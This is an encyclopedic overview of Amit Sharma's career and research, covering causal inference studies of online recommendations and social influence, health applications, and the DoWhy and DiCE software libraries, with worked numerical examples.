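# Amit Sharma: career and research, from Cornell to Microsoft Research India

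## Education, posts, collaborators and honours

Amit Sharma is a computer scientist at Microsoft Research India. He works on causal inference, which means estimating the effects of actions. He studied at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kharagpur and received his doctorate from Cornell University in 2015. Since then he has worked at Microsoft Research, first in New York and then in India. He and his colleague Emre Kıcıman introduced DoWhy, an open-source software library for causal analysis.

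His subject has changed a lot in that time. Early on he tried to measure how much of what people do online is caused by recommendation systems. He now works mainly on getting large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce text, to reason reliably. Both the early and late work draw on an idea in his Microsoft profile, *Amit Sharma*, where he proposes treating a modern algorithm as an intervention, "just like a medical treatment or an economic policy", whose effects must be measured before anyone credits or blames it. In a newer account, a copy of his personal homepage also titled *Amit Sharma*, he dates his interest in LLMs to early 2023 and describes his aim as joining two things that seem not to fit: language models, which are "messy but generalizable", and causal reasoning, which is "principled but rigid".

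### The causal vocabulary

This example introduces terms that recur throughout his work. A customer planning a camping trip opens an online shop's page for a tent. The page recommends a sleeping bag, and the customer clicks on it and buys it. The recommendation may not have caused the sale, because the trip was a reason to buy a sleeping bag with or without a prompt. The trip also led the customer to the tent page, where they saw the recommendation. The trip is therefore a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the supposed cause (seeing the recommendation) and the outcome (buying), and so can create a misleading correlation between them.

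The shop's click logs are *observational data*, meaning data recorded without an experiment that assigns the cause at random. To get experimental data, the shop could flip a coin for each visitor to the tent page and hide the recommendation if it came up tails. Both groups would then have roughly the same proportion of campers, so any sizeable difference in sales would come from the recommendation. A company can run this experiment on its own site, but outside researchers usually can't, so it matters how much they can learn from the logs alone.

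A *causal graph* is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that run from causes to effects. The graph for the tent page has three arrows: from the trip to seeing the recommendation, from the trip to the purchase, and from the recommendation to the purchase. The trip therefore creates a second route between the recommendation and the purchase. To measure how strongly the recommendation affects the purchase, an analyst has to block that route, for instance by comparing only customers with similar plans (if the shop has any record of their plans).

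A *counterfactual* is a statement of what would have happened if something had been different, such as that a customer would have bought a sleeping bag even if the page had not recommended it. Nobody can observe this directly, because the page did show the recommendation. In a talk abstract from his time as a postdoc (*Technical Talks*), Sharma applied the same question to a whole business, asking what happens to total customer activity if a company changes or removes its recommendation system. He argued that predictive models built on correlations can be counterproductive for such questions.

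### Education and posts

Sharma finished a B.Tech. in computer science at IIT Kharagpur in 2010, according to his homepage. He did his doctorate at Cornell under Dan Cosley. His dissertation, *The Interplay of Personal Preference and Social Influence in Sharing Networks* (2015), examines how to separate people's own tastes from the influence of others.

From 2015 to 2017 Sharma was a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research in New York, working with Jake Hofman and Duncan Watts. Hofman is a founding member of that laboratory and, according to Math for America's *Jake Hofman*, works in computational social science, which uses computational and statistical methods to study how people behave and interact. Watts has since moved to a chair at the University of Pennsylvania, his listed affiliation in an article with Rothschild, Pickens and colleagues.

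Sharma continued to work with Hofman and Watts after his post ended. The three had a paper at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation in June 2015 and published "Prediction and explanation in social systems" in *Science* in February 2017. Two more papers followed after Sharma left New York, both listed in Watts's *Curriculum Vitae* (University of Pennsylvania, 2021). A 2018 paper with Hofman and Watts in the *Annals of Applied Statistics* presents a method for identifying causal effects. Sharma wrote "Predicting History", published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019, with Watts and three others.

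Sharma then joined Microsoft Research India. In September 2026, Microsoft listed him as a Principal Researcher there. Sharma says he has colleagues in the Machine Learning and AI group and the Technology and Empowerment group.

Sharma's role in papers has changed as he has become more senior. Microsoft's list of his publications has 17 entries from January 2023 to February 2026, the most recent of which is *interwhen* (2026), by Bhat, Chanda and colleagues. He is first author of none of them and last author of eleven, a position that in computer science usually goes to the senior member of a team. Some of the junior first authors probably came through the internships and postdoctoral positions he advertises on his homepage, or through the laboratory's fellowship programme for people who have not yet started a doctorate.

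### Collaborators

Kıcıman is Sharma's most frequent co-author in his work at Microsoft. *About the Authors*, which contains the biographies the two supplied for a joint tutorial, describes Kıcıman as a Principal Researcher at Microsoft Research AI with a Stanford doctorate. He had earlier applied machine learning to fault management in large internet services. He had also developed methods for linking names in web text to the things they refer to, and Microsoft deployed these methods in its search engine, Bing. By July 2026 Microsoft gave his title as Partner Research Manager.

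The two taught together before they published much together. According to Webis' bibliography page *Amit Sharma*, they gave a three-hour tutorial on causal inference and counterfactual reasoning at a web search and data mining conference in Melbourne in February 2019. They also presented a Microsoft webinar on the fundamentals of causal inference in December 2020. Microsoft's list has nine entries for their joint papers, dated from March 2021 to August 2024, including a 2021 report with Cheng Zhang and Vasilis Syrgkanis and a 2024 journal article on causal reasoning in LLMs with Robert Ness and Chenhao Tan.

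Tan began working with Sharma earlier, on a different subject. In December 2019 they had a workshop paper with Divyat Mahajan. A month later, with Ramaravind Mothilal, they presented the research behind DiCE, a tool that explains a machine learning system's decision by showing what change in the input would have altered it. They published further papers in 2021 and 2022, and the 2024 LLM article is the latest of their five joint papers.

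Two of Sharma's more recent collaborators are Vineeth Balasubramanian, who first appears as a co-author in January 2022 at a computer vision conference, and Nagarajan Natarajan, who first appears in July 2023 at a conference on uncertainty in AI. Both have continued to work with Sharma as his research turned to language models. *interwhen*, by Bhat and seven co-authors, including Balasubramanian, Natarajan and Subbarao Kambhampati, presents a framework for monitoring a model's reasoning while it works on an answer.

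In his first years in India, Sharma wrote as much with people who study health and technology in poorer communities as with machine learning researchers. Sachin Pendse co-wrote six papers with him between May 2019 and April 2021, one of them in a psychiatry journal. In 2019 and 2020, Bill Thies co-wrote four papers with him and Devansh Mehta co-wrote five. Microsoft's list has fewer papers of this kind after 2021.

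### Honours

Sharma won his first award, the Honda Young Engineer and Scientist Award, as a computer science undergraduate at IIT Kharagpur. He dates it to 2009, while the Honda Foundation's *Honda Y-E-S Award in India* lists him among the 2008 awardees. The dates probably differ because the award ceremony in New Delhi took place on February 11, 2009 (Honda Foundation, *Honda Y-E-S Award 2008 in India Award Ceremony Highlights*). The foundation chose ten students, five of them from Kharagpur, from more than 100 applicants at five IITs, based on academic performance, an interview and an essay. Each received $3,000, with a further $10,000 on offer for training or study in Japan, according to siliconindia's *IIT students receive Young Engineers and Scientists award* (2009).

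Sharma won a Yahoo! Key Scientific Challenges Award in 2012, while at Cornell. Yahoo! gave these awards to doctoral students for research proposals on seven problems it thought important for the web. There were 30 winners that year, according to Georgia Tech's *Students Named 2012 Yahoo! Key Scientific Challenges Winners*. The funding was modest, at $5,000 for unrestricted research use according to the University of Illinois' *Yahoo! Key Scientific Challenge Award*, but winners also got exclusive access to some of Yahoo!'s datasets and a chance to work with its scientists. The data may well have been more useful than the money to a student of online behaviour, since companies rarely let outsiders see their logs.

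Sharma reports a Best Paper Honorable Mention at the 2016 Conference on Computer-Supported Cooperative Work and Social Computing (CSCW), an Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) meeting on how people use technology together. The honour appears to have been for "Distinguishing between Personal Preferences and Social Influence in Online Activity Feeds", written with Cosley, which is his only paper in the proceedings, ACM's *CSCW '16* (2016). The paper addresses the same problem as his dissertation. Sharma shared a second honourable mention at CSCW in 2019 with Thies, Mehta and three others.

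Two later distinctions came from machine learning venues. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) put a 2023 paper by Jivat Neet Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma in the top 25% of those it accepted. Sharma attributes this to the paper's new understanding of out-of-distribution generalization, the problem of making a model work on data unlike its training data. In 2024 the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) made the article on LLMs and causal reasoning a finalist for its Outstanding Certification, and ICLR selected it for presentation at the 2025 conference. The TMLR distinction is arguably the stronger of the two, since a quarter of ICLR's accepted papers is a large number.

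In a July 2024 entry on his homepage, Sharma reports that he received an industry award, the AI Gamechangers Award for 2023–24, from NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology companies. NASSCOM set up the programme to encourage the adoption of AI in India, and its *AI Gamechangers 2022* invited entries from companies, startups, government bodies, universities and charities. The first edition drew more than 300 applicants. Microsoft, Sharma's employer, was "Innovation Partner" for that edition, as the company's India president, Anant Maheshwari, wrote in NASSCOM's *AI Gamechangers*. This is no evidence of favouritism three years later, but it does make the award a little less independent of his employer than his academic awards are.

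### Professional service

Sharma was an early member of the research community that studies whether algorithms treat people fairly. In 2017 he co-organised the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency at the ACM's conference on recommender systems. By the time the tutorial biographies were written, he sat on the steering committee of FAT*, the main conference on those three subjects. He had also been the lead organiser of a workshop in Bangalore on AI for social good, which Microsoft ran with the University of Southern California. Sharma and Kıcıman both mention serving on programme committees, which choose a conference's papers, and Kıcıman chaired the steering committee of a conference on the web and social media from 2013 to 2017.

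His invited talks have followed the topics of his research. In December 2022 he spoke at a Cambridge workshop on causal methods in environmental science, and in September 2023 he gave a keynote at a German symposium on AI, causality and medicine. In December 2024 he spoke about causality and large models at a workshop of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences.

Sharma says TMLR nominated him in July 2024 as an action editor, who finds reviewers for a submission and decides whether to accept it. He may have served for a time, but he was not among TMLR's action editors in late November 2026.

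## Observational studies of online platforms and health services

### Taste and influence among friends

In his 2015 dissertation, Sharma studied how much friends influence each other's tastes, a question sociologists have struggled with for decades. Friends tend to like the same songs, books and films. They may influence each other, but people also tend to befriend others who resemble them, which sociologists call *homophily*. Influence and homophily would leave the same pattern in a website's records, so counting the tastes that friends share can't distinguish between them.

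Sharma and Cosley (2016), in *Distinguishing between Personal Preferences and Social Influence in Online Activity Feeds*, studied the problem in activity feeds, the lists on a social site that show what a user's friends have recently done. They measured *copy-influence*, which is how often users do something because they have just seen a friend do it in the feed. On the music site Last.fm, for example, a user might see that a friend has marked a song as "loved" and then do the same. The paper received an honourable mention at CSCW.

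The method compares friends with strangers. Feeds rarely show what strangers do, so if a user's actions match a stranger's, the reason is probably shared taste or something outside the feed, such as an advertisement. For each of a user's friends, Sharma and Cosley looked for a stranger who was about as active as the friend and whose past choices were as similar to the user's as the friend's were. They measured similarity as the number of items both people had acted on, divided by the number either had acted on. Using later data, they then computed how often the user repeated one of the friends' ten latest actions and how often one of the matched strangers' ten latest. The difference between the two rates is the estimate of copy-influence.

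On Last.fm, 1.5% of users' loves repeated a friend's recent love, but only an estimated 0.3% were due to copy-influence. Sharma and Cosley also analysed existing datasets from Goodreads (books), Flixster (films) and Flickr (photographs). Across the four sites, copy-influence accounted for between 0.2% and 0.7% of users' actions. Copying's share of the overlap between friends varied far more, from under 15% on Flixster to over 85% on Flickr. This is probably because people can hear about a film anywhere and need hours to watch it, whereas they usually find Flickr photos on Flickr and can like them at a glance.

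Sharma and Cosley also tested the procedure on simulated data in which they set the amount of copying. When 10% of actions were copies, the estimate was 12%, and when 1% were copies, it was 2%. The procedure seems to overestimate copying, which supports the conclusion that copying is rare. But it uses past choices to measure taste, so if friends shaped those choices years ago, it counts their influence as taste. It also leaves out influence outside the feed. They point out that even one influenced action in a hundred may add up over time. Their model also assumes a feed that shows the newest actions first, so it fits less well where an algorithm ranks the feed, as on Facebook.

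### What recommendations cause

*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) addresses a similar question about online shops. Earlier estimates, based on click counts, were that recommendations generated roughly 10–30% of a site's activity and revenue. The paper divides these clicks into two kinds. A *causal click* takes customers to a product page they would not otherwise have visited. A *convenience click* saves them a search for something they would have found anyway, such as a sleeping bag that a camper already needed. Both kinds look the same in the logs. Convenience clicks are probably common, because Amazon bases its "Customers who bought this also bought" recommendations on products that appeal to the same people.

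A surge in visits to one product can help separate the two. Suppose a television programme features the tent and visits to its page jump overnight. If the programme also made people want sleeping bags, direct visits to the sleeping bag's page (through search or browsing) should rise too. If direct visits stay flat, demand for the sleeping bag probably hasn't changed, and neither has the number of convenience clicks. Any additional clicks on the recommendation then come from more people seeing it.

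Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Ordinary day | Day of the surge |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to the tent page | 100 | 600 |
| Clicks from there to the sleeping bag | 20 | 40 |
| Direct visits to the sleeping bag | 50 | 50 |

On the ordinary day, 20 of the 100 visitors (20%) click on the recommendation. The surge brings 500 more visits but only 20 more clicks, so the causal click rate is 20/500, or 4%. At that rate, the recommendation causes 4 of the ordinary day's 20 clicks, and the other 16 are convenience clicks. If direct visits to the sleeping bag had jumped from 50 to 300, an analyst would have to discard the surge, because the programme might have made people want camping gear in general.

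The data came from 2.1 million users of Internet Explorer who had installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their browsing history. Between September 2013 and May 2014, they made 23.4 million visits to the pages of 1.38 million Amazon products. Amazon's web addresses contain a code for how the visitor reached the page, so the researchers could separate recommendation clicks from direct visits. They found 4,774 surges, affecting 4,126 products, in which daily visits rose to at least five times their usual level. They kept the roughly 90% of surges in which direct visits to the recommended products stayed fairly stable. The causal click rate was about 3%, and at least 75% of the recommendation clicks would probably have happened anyway.

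Earlier researchers had usually started with a known event, such as a book's appearance on Oprah Winfrey's show, and looked for its effects. In a talk abstract, *Data Mining for Causal Inference*, Sharma argued that searching the data for such events is a more general way to answer causal questions.

### The split-door criterion

Large surges are rare and tend to happen to popular products. In *Split-door criterion*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2016) replaced the search for surges with a statistical test that also works on ordinary traffic. The *Annals of Applied Statistics* published the paper in 2018.

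The method splits visits to the recommended product into recommendation clicks and direct visits. The tent page's recommendation doesn't cause direct visits to the sleeping bag, but hidden demand, such as a planned camping trip, should affect both kinds of visit. Direct visits can therefore reveal an unobservable confounder. The analyst takes a 15-day period and tests whether daily visits to the tent page are statistically independent of daily direct visits to the sleeping bag. If they are, the analyst treats the ordinary click rate for that period as the causal one, and otherwise discards the period.

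A simple linear model shows why this works. Let *x* be visits to the tent page, *d* direct visits to the sleeping bag, and *u* hidden demand for the sleeping bag. Suppose that

*x* = *a·u* + noise and *d* = *b·u* + noise,

where the two noise terms are independent of each other and of *u*. The covariance of *x* and *d*, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, is then *a·b*·Var(*u*), where Var(*u*) is the variance of demand. If the covariance is zero and *b* is not, then either *a* is zero, meaning that demand for the sleeping bag doesn't affect visits to the tent page, or demand didn't vary during the period. In both cases, demand can't confound the click rate.

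The method thus requires *b* to be nonzero, a condition that Sharma and colleagues call *connectedness*. Every hidden factor that affects both visits to the tent page and clicks on the recommendation must also affect direct visits. The researchers can't confirm this from the data. The condition would fail if some people who wanted a sleeping bag reached it only through recommendations, which seems unlikely on a site with a search box. The researchers also added an artificial confounder to their data to see how far the estimate would move. Sharma later tried to make this kind of check routine with DoWhy.

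Fifteen days of data may also be too few to reveal a real correlation, so the researchers set a strict threshold for independence. Over 7,000 of about 114,000 combinations of product pair and period passed. More than 20,000 would have passed a looser threshold, but about one in five of those might have been invalid.

In the periods that passed, the causal click rate was 2.6%, compared with 9.6% from simply counting clicks across all the pairs. This again implies that nearly 75% of recommendation clicks would have happened anyway, ranging from 50% to 80% across product categories. The result agrees closely with the 2015 one, which supports the methods, but both papers used the same browsing logs, so the second is not an independent replication.

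### From clicks to Amazon's total traffic

Sharma writes in his Microsoft profile that recommendation engines such as Amazon's account for less than 10% of traffic. The closest figure in the two papers is the 2015 paper's estimate that recommendations caused roughly 8% of all page visits. About 30% of visits in the logs came from recommendations of all types, and the estimate assumes that recommendations caused a quarter of those. But the quarter comes from surges and from only one type of recommendation, "Customers who bought this also bought".

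Sharma and colleagues give the 8% figure with caveats and note that it fits the results of a randomised experiment. In 2012, Belluf, Xavier and Giglio randomly assigned 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site to see recommendations or not, and found that recommendations increased page views per user by 5–9%. The "less than 10%" in Sharma's profile is therefore plausible, but it is an extrapolation and is stated more firmly there than in the paper.

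There are other reasons not to apply the estimates too widely. Ebooks made up a disproportionate share of the surges, and visitors during surges had more specialised interests than usual. The split-door sample matches Amazon's mix of product categories better, but it includes only products that received at least ten visits from toolbar users on some day. Both studies measured page visits rather than purchases, which the logs couldn't reliably identify. They estimated the effect of recommendations on one product page at a time. If Amazon removed every recommendation, customers would probably search more, so the effect of the whole system may be smaller than these estimates suggest.

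### The limits of prediction

Sharma, Hofman and Watts also studied how well anyone can predict what will become popular. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016), which they wrote with two other researchers, used 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites. The researchers tried to predict how many retweets each tweet would get, using only information available before it was posted. They scored their predictions by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means doing no better than guessing the average every time.

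The best model reached 0.48. A model that used only a user's average number of past retweets did almost as well as one that used all the features, while models that used only the tweet's content, including the same link's past success, stayed below 0.05. Martin and colleagues took this as a sign that much of the remaining variation is random, but accept that new data or better models might still improve the score.

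They then simulated the spread of posts through a network like Twitter's, where they knew exactly how contagious each post was. When all posts were equally contagious, the best possible R² was about 0.93 at realistic settings. When contagiousness varied by 15% between posts, the best possible R² fell to 0.60. The simulation treats every retweet as partly a matter of chance and uses a very simple network, so these exact limits may not apply to Twitter.

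In *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (2017), Hofman, Sharma and Watts argue that social scientists and computer scientists should learn from each other. In their view, social scientists tend to look for causal explanations without checking how well they predict outcomes, while computer scientists often pursue predictive accuracy on questions that matter little. If success depends partly on luck, even a good explanation of why one song became a hit will be incomplete, so researchers also need to know how much anyone could have predicted.

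To show how easily researchers can reach different conclusions, the three reanalysed Twitter data with one simple model. They varied the task, the way they scored it, and the popularity threshold for filtering out unpopular tweets or defining a success. A researcher who predicts which tweets will pass a popularity threshold could call the results "extremely accurate". Another who predicts the number of retweets and uses R² would find that the model leaves 60% of the variation unexplained. Both choices are defensible, so Hofman and colleagues recommend that researchers agree on common tasks and measures, and publicly register their plans before claiming to have confirmed a hypothesis.

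### Mental health forums and tuberculosis treatment

After he moved to India, Sharma applied causal methods to health. In *Causal Factors of Effective Psychosocial Outcomes in Online Mental Health Communities*, Saha and Sharma (2020) studied more than 300,000 posts by about 39,000 people on TalkLife, an online community where people support each other through mental distress. They started with the outcome and looked for what may have led to it, whereas most causal studies start with a treatment and measure its effects. Epidemiologists also work back from outcomes in case-control studies, which compare the histories of people with and without a disease.

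Saha and Sharma found that the diversity, adaptability and style of the language in supportive messages mattered, but the quantity of support and how quickly it came were not causally relevant. A forum could use this to advise people on how to write replies. However, the replies were not randomly assigned. Someone in a severe crisis may attract different replies and also be less likely to improve, and researchers can adjust for such differences only if they appear in the posts. The results also may not hold on forums with different users and rules.

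Sharma also worked with computer scientist Milind Tambe's group on a study of tuberculosis patients. *Learning to Prescribe Interventions for Tuberculosis Patients Using Digital Adherence Data*, presented at the data mining conference KDD in 2019, uses records from 99DOTS, a system in which patients in India confirm by phone that they have taken their medicine. The records cover nearly 17,000 patients and 2.1 million doses in Mumbai. The researchers trained a deep learning model to predict who was likely to miss doses, so that health workers could contact those patients first.

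Health workers were already contacting some patients, but the data doesn't show when. If a patient missed several doses and started taking the medicine again after a worker visited, a model trained on this record could learn that such patients recover without help, and so rate the next one as low risk. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), a later overview of this and related projects, says that the researchers addressed this using their knowledge of the rules health workers follow when deciding whom to contact.

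With the model, health workers could reach 21% more patients and step in before 76% more missed doses than with the existing rules of thumb. In a separate case study, the researchers trained a model directly on a decision that health workers face, instead of on predictive accuracy alone, and its solutions were 15% better. The first two figures measure how many patients and missed doses the model could flag in time. A trial with health workers would be needed to show how many patients would take their medicine as a result. A phone call is also imperfect evidence that a patient has taken a pill.

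## Software and methods for causal analysis

### DoWhy

In studies such as those of Amazon's recommendations, Sharma and Kıcıman had to start from scratch each time in working out how the data could reveal an effect, choosing a statistical method and checking the result. In August 2018 they released DoWhy, a free Python library that combines these steps. Its name alludes to the do-calculus, Judea Pearl's rules for deriving the effects of actions from a causal graph. In Microsoft Research's launch announcement, *DoWhy*, they wrote that researchers who build their own analyses vary widely in how well they test key assumptions, and some barely test them.

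Causal claims are harder to test than predictions. Researchers can test a predictive model on data they held back, but no held-back data contains the right answer to a causal question, because nobody can observe a counterfactual. The result therefore depends on assumptions. DoWhy, a software library by Sharma and Kıcıman (2020), makes users state those assumptions and divides an analysis into four steps: model, identify, estimate and refute.

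A company might want to know whether a discount on new products (the supposed cause) increases how much a customer spends over the next year (the outcome). This example is adapted from Microsoft's *Causal Inference User Guide* (2020).

The analyst first models the problem as a causal graph. Large customers spend more, and sales staff may offer them more discounts, so customer size is a confounder with arrows to both discount and spending. Some account managers give discounts more freely than others, which adds an arrow from manager to discount. The graph can be incomplete, and DoWhy then treats the remaining variables as potential confounders.

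DoWhy then uses the graph to identify ways of calculating the effect from the available data, and in this example it finds two. The analyst can compare customers of the same size, so that size doesn't distort the result, or use the account manager as an *instrument*, a variable that affects the discount but has no other connection with spending. If the company assigns customers to managers more or less arbitrarily, any sizeable difference in spending between generous and strict managers' customers should come from the discounts. If the company has no record of size and managers choose their own customers, neither method works, and the analyst learns this before calculating anything.

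The third step is to estimate the effect. Here are some invented figures for 200 customers:

| | With discount | Without discount |
|---|---|---|
| Large customers | 80 customers, average $110,000 | 20 customers, average $100,000 |
| Small customers | 20 customers, average $30,000 | 80 customers, average $20,000 |

Customers with a discount spend $94,000 on average and those without one spend $36,000, so a simple comparison suggests that a discount adds $58,000. But most of this gap exists because large customers get most of the discounts. Among customers of the same size, the difference is only $10,000. In symbols, if *w* stands for customer size, the estimate is

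effect = Σ P(*w*) × (average spending with discount at *w* − average spending without discount at *w*),

where P(*w*) is the share of customers of each size. This gives 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $10,000. With many confounders the calculation gets harder, and DoWhy offers several statistical methods for it, including some from other libraries.

### Trying to refute an estimate

In the last step, the analyst looks for signs that the estimate is wrong. A *placebo test* replaces the real discount data with random values and repeats the calculation. Random values can't affect spending, so the new estimate should be close to zero. If it isn't, the code or the statistical method may be faulty. In Carlos Mendez's *Causal Inference with DoWhy*, an estimated effect of job training falls from $1,676 to $62 under this test.

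Another test adds an artificial confounder, as Sharma and his colleagues had done in the split-door study. The analyst can make it stronger and see when the $10,000 effect disappears. For example, sales staff might give discounts to customers they expect to grow, without recording those expectations. If even a weak confounder like this could account for the whole effect, the estimate is fragile. However, the test can't show whether such a confounder exists. According to DoWhy's *Release notes* (2022), version 0.9 extended this kind of analysis to non-linear models, using a method from a paper Sharma co-wrote.

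Passing these tests doesn't prove that the graph is right. The misleading $58,000 estimate would pass the placebo test too. Random discounts have no connection with customer size, so the placebo estimate would fall to zero whether or not size had confounded the original one. In *DoWhy*, Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2021) say that placebo tests can detect errors in any part of an analysis, but they accept that causal assumptions "cannot be fully verified". The tests check only some of what should be true if the assumptions hold.

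Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a *mediator*, a variable through which a cause produces its effect. Suppose discounts raise spending only by prompting customers to place more orders. An analyst who mistakes the number of orders for a confounder will compare only customers with the same number of orders, which hides the effect. In their simulated example, this mistake gives a precise estimate of zero when the true effect is about 10 (9, by the equations in their appendix). Collecting more data would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. To find the mistake, the analyst needs outside knowledge or a randomised experiment.

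DoWhy depends on its users to draw a good causal graph. Sharma and his co-authors found that experts often struggle to do this, and that some confuse correlation with causation. This is partly why Sharma later became interested in using language models to draft graphs.

### The move to PyWhy

In May 2022, Sharma and Kıcıman announced in Microsoft Research's *DoWhy evolves to independent PyWhy model to help causal inference grow* that DoWhy was moving to PyWhy, a new open-source organisation with independent governance. Users had installed the library more than a million times by then. PyWhy's first outside collaborator was Amazon Web Services, which contributed methods for attributing a change or an unusual result to its causes.

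PyWhy's *DoWhy*, the library's current home page, describes features well beyond the original four steps. Users can now simulate the effects of a change, measure how strongly one variable influences another, or trace an anomaly to its source. The number of contributors grew from 31 in 2020 to 99 by early 2026. In spring 2026 the latest version was 0.14, and PyPI Stats' *dowhy* showed about 142,000 downloads in a month. That overstates the number of users, since automated systems often reinstall the same software, but DoWhy is clearly still in wide use. According to Star History's *py-why/dowhy*, about 8,400 people had bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub by November 2026, up from 2,300 in 2020.

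### DiCE

DoWhy estimates the effects of an action, while DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) shows what would change a machine learning model's decision. In a January 2020 Microsoft Research blog post, *Open-source library provides explanation for machine learning through diverse counterfactuals*, Sharma imagines a person whose loan application an algorithm has rejected. The lender could list the features that counted most, such as income and credit score, but the list wouldn't tell the applicant what to do next. Changing the most important feature may not reverse the decision, and some features, such as age, are beyond the applicant's control.

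A *counterfactual explanation* instead describes a similar applicant whom the model would have approved, for example one who earns $10,000 more. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this approach in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) and suggested giving people several different explanations. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan developed a way to generate a varied set at once in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019).

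Let *x* be the rejected application, *f* the model, *y* the desired decision and *c*₁ to *c*ₖ the *k* counterfactuals. DiCE looks for the set that minimises

(1/*k*) Σ yloss(*f*(*c*ᵢ), *y*) + (*λ*₁/*k*) Σ dist(*c*ᵢ, *x*) − *λ*₂ diversity(*c*₁, …, *c*ₖ).

The first term penalises counterfactuals that the model would still reject. This penalty drops to zero once a counterfactual is safely past the model's threshold, so it does not favour a $50,000 raise where $10,000 would be enough. The second term penalises distance from the original application, and the third rewards variety. The weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ balance the three terms.

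DiCE measures diversity by building a matrix of similarities, 1/(1 + distance), between every pair of counterfactuals and taking its determinant. For two counterfactuals at distance *d*, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + *d*)². Identical counterfactuals score 0, those at distance 1 score 0.75, and those at distance 3 score about 0.94. The score rises quickly at first and then levels off, so extreme changes made just for variety add little to it.

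Mothilal and colleagues tested whether a few counterfactuals could help someone guess how a model treats similar cases. In place of a person, they used a simple program that gives each new case the same decision as the most similar example it has seen. They tested it on US census records, with a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000. Given four counterfactuals and the original case, the program had an F1 score of 0.44. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and here measures how well the program found cases with the opposite decision to the original while avoiding false alarms. LIME, an established method that fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one case, scored 0.19. But counterfactuals generated without the diversity term usually did about as well, so the result supports counterfactual explanations in general more than diversity. The researchers left a study with real people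 for future work.

### Changes that people can't make

In the same paper, one of the four counterfactuals DiCE generated for a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree, for whom the model predicted a higher income. The woman couldn't act on this, but it is useful to someone checking the model for bias, since it suggests that sex may affect the prediction. Users can tell DiCE to keep features such as sex fixed, but this doesn't solve the problem of features that depend on each other, such as education and age. More than a third of the counterfactuals that changed a person's education were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without increasing the person's age.

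Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object more broadly that a change in a feature may not correspond to any single action. Suppose a lender's model uses income and time in the current job, and a rejected applicant is told they need to earn $5,000 more. If the applicant moves to a better-paid job, time in the job goes back to zero, and the model may reject the application again. If the applicant waits for a raise, both features improve, so a smaller raise might be enough. The explanation assumes that everything else stays the same, but time in the job changes in both cases.

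Sharma acknowledged these problems in his blog post. The DiCE paper's remedy is to let users list known causal relationships and have the software discard counterfactuals that violate them. Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, go further and argue that feasibility is "fundamentally a causal concept", which statistical patterns alone can't capture. For example, many people of the applicant's age may have a master's degree, but the applicant can't get one immediately.

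They therefore changed how the method measures distance. If a feature has known causes, the method compares its new value with the value those causes predict, not with its old value. A counterfactual that adds a degree then scores better if it also adds the years needed to earn it. In a second version, people label suggestions as feasible or not, and the method learns from the labels. Both versions produced more feasible counterfactuals in tests on the census records and simulated data, but they still require someone to supply the causal knowledge. Barocas and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify all the constraints in advance.

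Even a feasible change may not have the effect the model predicts. DiCE also suggested that the 22-year-old get married, probably because married people in the data earned more, but marrying wouldn't necessarily raise her income. The loan case is different because the model itself makes the decision. A change that flips its output will get the applicant the loan as long as the lender keeps the same model, though it may not make the applicant more likely to repay.

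DiCE remains a standard method despite these limits. The review *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes it as well suited to finance and healthcare, and *DiCE-Extended* (2025) builds on it to make the explanations more robust. The objections above suggest caution about using DiCE to give advice in either field unless an expert in that field has checked its output.

### When models fail

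Sharma also used causal graphs to study why models fail on new data. A model that learns to recognise handwritten digits may rely on their colour if colour happens to match the right answer in training, and then fail when the colours change. A common remedy is to constrain training, for example by requiring the model's internal features to be statistically independent of colour. In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) proved that no single constraint of this kind works for every dataset, because the right one depends on how the data arose. If the digit determines its colour, features that are independent of colour would also lose information about the digit, so the constraint should apply only among images with the same label. If a third factor influences both, that constraint can be wrong. With their method,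 CACM, the user specifies how each attribute relates to the label, and this determines the constraint. On coloured digits CACM reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 50.0% for the best of 15 other methods and a possible maximum of 75%. When the digits' rotation changed too, its lead shrank to 54.1% against 49.3%. These were small image models, and CACM can't correct for misleading attributes that nobody recorded. According to release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms, a later version of DoWhy added prediction of this kind, with a guide by Kaur.

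The other study concerns *probing classifiers*, small programs that researchers train to detect a concept, such as gender, in a model's internal features. Some methods try to remove the concept by deleting whatever the probe relies on. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that this can damage the model if the concept correlates with its task. Suppose a model predicts people's professions, and profession correlates with gender in the data. Even if the gender features alone are enough to detect gender perfectly, the probe may also use profession features, because they help it separate the two groups by a wider margin. Deleting what the probe uses then damages features the model needs to predict professions. To test this, the researchers took models that didn't use the concept, so removing it should have made no difference.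 In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, repeated removal reduced the model to random guessing whenever the concept and the task were correlated, a drop in accuracy that could be mistaken for evidence that the model had relied on the concept. The proofs cover two removal methods under simplified conditions, and the experiments used RoBERTa, a language model far smaller than today's. Kumar and colleagues conjectured that other methods based on probes would fail similarly, and recommended checking any removal method on a model that doesn't use the concept.

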